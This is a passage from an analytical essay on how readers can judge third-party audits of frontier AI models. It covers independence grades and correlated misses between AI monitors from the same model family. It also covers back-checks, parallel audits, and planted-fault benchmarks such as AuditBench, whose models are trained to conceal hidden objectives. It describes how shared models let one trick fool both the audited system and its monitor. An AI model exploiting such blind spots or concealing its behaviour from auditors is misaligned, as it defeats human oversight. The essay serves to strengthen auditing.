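|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The auditee reviews itself | The auditee's managers, through a separate team | The auditee hires and pays an outside organisation | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access |
| What AI models and tools do auditor and auditee share? | The same model version, tools and safeguards | Some tools or safeguards, but not the model version | At most a cloud provider | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data independently |
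| Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? | The AI agent itself | The company that runs the agent | Nobody after signing, but the company could have invented it earlier | Only someone who can break into secure hardware |

Readers could easily overlook the question about shared models. Suppose an evaluator uses an AI model to read thousands of records of what the tested model did and to flag anything suspicious. If both models come from the same family, a trick that fools one may fool the other. If each would miss a certain fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

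P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 10 per cent, both models miss the fault 1 per cent of the time if their errors are unrelated, and 5.5 per cent of the time if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, whenever one model misses the fault the other does too, so the second model adds nothing.

Adding more models helps less when their judgments are correlated. If each pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, n reviewers provide n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions, which never exceeds two when ρ is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, so using several suppliers doesn't solve the problem. Those judges were scoring text, and the figure may differ for audits. A person who rereads a random sample of the records shares none of the models' components, though people and models may still find the same faults hard to spot.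 If either side keeps its models and tools secret, the protocol allows a grade of at most 1 on this question.

Authentic evidence can still mislead. A verification company that applied the protocol to its own records of 3,413 web addresses excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those, its software had stopped exactly at its size limit. A digital signature could prove that nobody had altered these records, but not that they were complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

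Ghanem and Al-Bander have not yet tested the protocol on audits with known faults. The company's use of it was a self-assessment, and their results come from a mathematical model whose inputs they chose. In that model, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the auditee catches and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults the auditee missed, for the types of fault it handles worst. An in-house team with different AI models and better-protected records catches and reports 51.6 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer that using different AI models can be worth more than hiring an outsider. But they assumed that the in-house team would report 60 per cent of what it caught. If it reported only 10 per cent, its figure would fall to 8.6 per cent, slightly below the outside firm's.

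Using the lowest of the three grades is easier to defend than averaging them. In the same model, averaging gave an audit too much credit in 92 per cent of the possible combinations, while using the lowest grade did so in 27 per cent. However, detection rates for audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from zero to 51.6 per cent, so a reader should ask for all three grades.

### A procedure for readers

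A reader can use both schemes as evidence of whether an outsider would have learned of a serious fault, but neither estimates the probability. The AALs mainly cover what the auditor could find, and the protocol covers who hired the auditor but not whether the auditor may publish.

An audit may be good evidence about one fault and worthless about another, so it helps to start with a single fault that would change the reader's decision, in the version of the system the reader cares about. An insurer might choose the ability to carry out a cyberattack, while a hospital might choose dangerous medical advice.

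The reader should then separately estimate the chance that the auditor would have discovered this fault and the chance that the reader would then have heard about it. Access, time, methods and staff affect the first, while publication rights, the auditor's dependence on the client and who chooses the next auditor affect the second. A range such as 10 to 30 per cent is better than a single figure because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

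Audit quality is the chance that the auditor finds a fault multiplied by the chance that it reports a fault it has found, so a severe weakness in either limits the result. If an auditor finds 90 per cent of faults and reports 10 per cent of those, the reader will hear of only 9 per cent, whereas averaging the two figures would give 50 per cent. A single weakness can also limit the chance of discovery. If a team can't test a model with web browsing switched on, it won't find a fault that appears only then, however skilled it is.

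Signals that have the same cause should count once. Suppose an auditor is large, famous, expensive and accredited, and each feature is twice as common among good auditors as among bad ones. If the features were unrelated, together they would raise the chance that the auditor is good from 50 to 94 per cent. If the other three follow from its size, the chance rises only to 67 per cent. A reader can test for this by asking whether any of the other features were surprising once they knew the auditor was large.

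The reader should also write down what is missing and widen the range to allow for it. How much an auditor's silence matters depends on how often others disclose. Suppose an auditor is equally likely to be diligent or lax before the reader checks whether it published its hours. If 80 per cent of diligent auditors and 40 per cent of lax ones publish theirs, an auditor that doesn't has a 25 per cent chance of being diligent. If only 10 and 5 per cent do, the chance is 49 per cent. An explicit refusal is more informative than silence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a developer denies them access without a good reason, and a reader can treat an auditor's refusals the same way.

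### Two invented audits

In this example, a large firm and a small specialist each test a model for a dangerous capability that is hard to bring out. Both report that they did not find it. Before the audits, the reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the capability.

| | Large firm | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3 million | None |
| Access | Two days, as an ordinary customer | Three months, with the model's internals, training records and staff |
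| Publication | The firm publishes its full report | The developer publishes whatever it chooses |
| Chance of discovering the capability | 5–20% | 60–85% |
| Chance that the reader hears of a discovery | 70–90% | 5–30% |
| Audit quality | 4–18% | 3–26% |
| Chance of the capability after a clean report | 8.4–9.7% | 7.6–9.7% |

The estimates in the table are judgements, and another reader might reasonably choose different ones. But on any plausible figures, neither clean report should be very reassuring, even though both auditors have impressive features.

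The firm's size and many other clients give it a reason to report honestly, but they don't give it more time with the model. The $3 million fee is also odd, because two days of testing can't cost that much. The firm may have spent the rest reviewing documents, which would help answer a different question, or it may have made a large profit that it hopes to repeat.

The specialist's lack of a fee matters much less than its contract. The specialist could be honest and still be unable to warn anyone outside the company. Its access might also earn the audit an AAL-2 label, which would mislead a reader who didn't know about the publication terms.

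The specialist's audit would be easier to fix than the firm's, which would need months of access and possibly different staff. If the specialist had the right to publish its conclusions and disclose any redactions, the chance that readers would hear of a discovery might rise to between 80 and 90 per cent. After a clean report, the estimated chance that the model has the capability would then fall to between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent, with no extra testing.

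The value of the specialist's audit also depends on the reader. Audit quality is 60 to 85 per cent for the developer's board if it receives the full findings, but at most 26 per cent for an insurer relying on the public summary.

This procedure is for clean reports. If either auditor reported a serious fault and gave evidence that others could check, the reader should take the finding seriously even if the audit was short.

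### How many checks does it take to judge an auditor?

Back-checks could replace some of this guesswork with a record of how often an auditor misses faults. But evaluators do few audits, and a short record is easy to misread. Suppose a good auditor misses 10 per cent of faults and a poor one misses 40 per cent. The good auditor has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five back-checks without a miss, and the poor one has an 8 per cent chance. With ten checks, the chances are 35 per cent and 0.6 per cent.

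A perfect score on ten checks is strong evidence of a good auditor, but requiring one would reject about two-thirds of good auditors. Allowing a few misses works better if there are enough checks.

| Faults checked | Misses allowed | Good auditor passes | Poor auditor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 0 | 35% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 5% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 5% |

Smaller differences take far more checks to detect. A test would need about 80 faults to fail four in five auditors who miss 20 per cent of faults but only one in twenty of those who miss 10 per cent.

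These figures count only checks on systems with a fault that the auditor could miss. If one system in ten has a serious fault, it will take about 50 ordinary back-checks to find five such systems. No frontier evaluator is likely to do 50 comparable audits soon. Testing an auditor on twenty versions of the same fault wouldn't solve the problem either, because an auditor that misses one will probably miss the others.

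### Repeat audits, parallel audits and planted faults

There are several ways to check an auditor's work, and each detects different problems.

| Method | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat audit | Whether the first auditor did the work and described it accurately | Both auditors may rely on the same poor method |
| Parallel audits | Whether other methods find other faults | Every team may miss the same fault, and each charges full price |
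| Planted faults | How often an auditor misses a fault that is known to be there | Real faults may be harder to find |

Repeat audits suit cases where the auditor might have skipped work or invented results, as in Gujarat. To limit the cost, the second auditor can redo a random part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a future oversight body could inspect auditors this way, giving the second auditor the same access as the first. They also want someone to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show how much a finding depends on the auditor.

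In a parallel audit, two or more teams examine the same system without seeing each other's results. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults they all missed. Suppose one team finds 12 minor faults, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would then be about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If both teams find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, though, the true number will be higher.

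A shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of extra teams. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a fault is undetectable by a method all three evaluators rely on, and that otherwise each independently misses it a quarter of the time. Each evaluator then misses the fault 40 per cent of the time, and all three miss it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that comparing reviewers in pairs can't show how common such faults are, and that studying this would require panels of at least three reviewers.

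Planted faults provide the most direct evidence of whether auditors can find problems. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The exercise also can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer.

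AuditBench extends the idea to models with many kinds of hidden behaviour, trained to different degrees not to confess when asked. This training matters because any auditor would do well on a model that admits its hidden behaviour under simple questioning. AuditBench compares auditing tools, but an oversight body could use similar models to compare auditors.

Such a test also needs some models without planted faults, or an auditor could score perfectly by calling every model dangerous. The verification company that applied Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol to itself also tested its software on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5 per cent. Even a well-designed test is weak evidence that an auditor would report a fault in a real product, because doing so may lose it a client, a risk it doesn't face with a practice model.

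### Why auditors must not know what will be checked

Once readers or regulators score a feature, auditors have a reason to improve the score without improving their work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful when people aim for it. An evaluator judged by the hours it works can work slowly, and a developer that wants an AAL-2 label can offer three months of access and then take weeks to answer each request.

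Inspections are harder to game only if nobody can predict them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits for the PCAOB, and he brought a confidential list of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect next. In 2016, senior KPMG staff obtained a new list and had colleagues revise the files of finished audits. The firm's inspection results improved substantially, although the revisions came too late to improve the audits. The staff obtained the list again in 2017, but others at the firm found out and reported it before anyone could change the files.

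KPMG admitted these facts and paid a $50 million penalty. The criminal convictions of the people involved did not stand. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) explains that an appeals court had ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information was not property under the wire-fraud law. That ruling concerned the scope of the law, so it doesn't cast doubt on what KPMG admitted.

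An inspection can be worthless if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be checked. Suppose an auditor skimps on half of its 20 audits and an inspector picks four at random. There is only a 4 per cent chance that the auditor did all four carefully. If the auditor knows which four will be picked, it can skimp on ten of the others without being caught.

KPMG also had a list in 2015, but there is no sign that staff altered files that year. By then the firm had locked all but two of them against editing. An inspector of AI audits should therefore have the auditor lock its records and store a copy of the tested model before the inspector chooses which audits to check. The choice should be partly random, because auditors could otherwise guess it from published criteria. KPMG hired a consultant to predict which audits the regulator would choose, and gave the consultant Sweet's confidential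 information about how the regulator chose.

KPMG's staff gamed their training scores too. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how some shared exam answers, while others changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark and sometimes passed with less than 25 per cent of the answers right. Training predicted more findings in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, but it might not have if readers had already been using course results to choose auditors.

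Developers can also game the tests by training on them. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to keep or train on an evaluator's questions without the evaluator's consent. Evaluators could also include distinctive text in their questions that would later reveal whether a model was trained on them.

### The least an auditor would have to disclose

To use the procedure, a reader would need to know:

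- which version and settings the auditor tested, and what it left out;
- the dates, hours and access, including any requests the developer refused;
- which AI models the auditor used to run or score its tests;
- which important facts came only from the developer;
- who chose and paid the auditor, and how much of its income and access depends on the developer;
- who could change or block the report, and whether anyone did;
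- the results of all back-checks and planted-fault tests, including misses and false alarms.

The last item has to cover every test the auditor took, because an auditor that took five and published only its best result would look much better than it was. According to Brundage and colleagues, the evaluators' standard AEF-1 already covers some of the list, including scope, limits on access and publication, and financial dependence. From 2028, Illinois law will require some of the items on the list, but not the hours or fees.

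Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold most of these items. An evaluator can disclose that it worked 900 hours, or that the developer removed two paragraphs, without revealing how to attack the model. A list of refused requests, however, could hint at what a developer is building, so the evaluator might describe them only by type, such as "training data". The evaluator should also keep its test questions secret, and whoever plants faults should publish the scores but not the faults. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the auditor attest that the public summary is fair, which would take little effort and reveal nothing confidential.

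Regulators have a stronger claim than the public to see confidential findings. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if confidentiality agreements can keep an assessor's findings from regulators, those findings can't lead to enforcement. A regulator can act on a fault without revealing trade secrets, so findings withheld from the public can still be shared with regulators.

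Writing these things down should cost little. If it took 40 hours at $250 an hour, it would add $10,000 to an AAL-1 audit, or about 2 to 3 per cent. Testing with planted faults would cost much more. Twenty full tests at AAL-1 prices would cost between $6 million and $12 million per evaluator, which few could afford. Affordable tests would have to be much shorter than real audits, and might reward quick methods over thorough ones. Evaluators could share the cost of preparing the models, but they would then have to keep the models secret from one another's staff.

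A strict standard could also keep out the new auditors that the market needs. If readers trusted only auditors with ten good back-checks, a new auditor could never get the clients it needed to earn them. Tests with planted faults help because a new auditor can take them before it has any clients, if somebody else pays. A reader should treat a missing record as a reason for uncertainty, not as evidence of failure, and a new auditor could build a record by doing a defined part of a larger audit under an established lead. New auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that without it, small auditors might turn down the riskiest systems.
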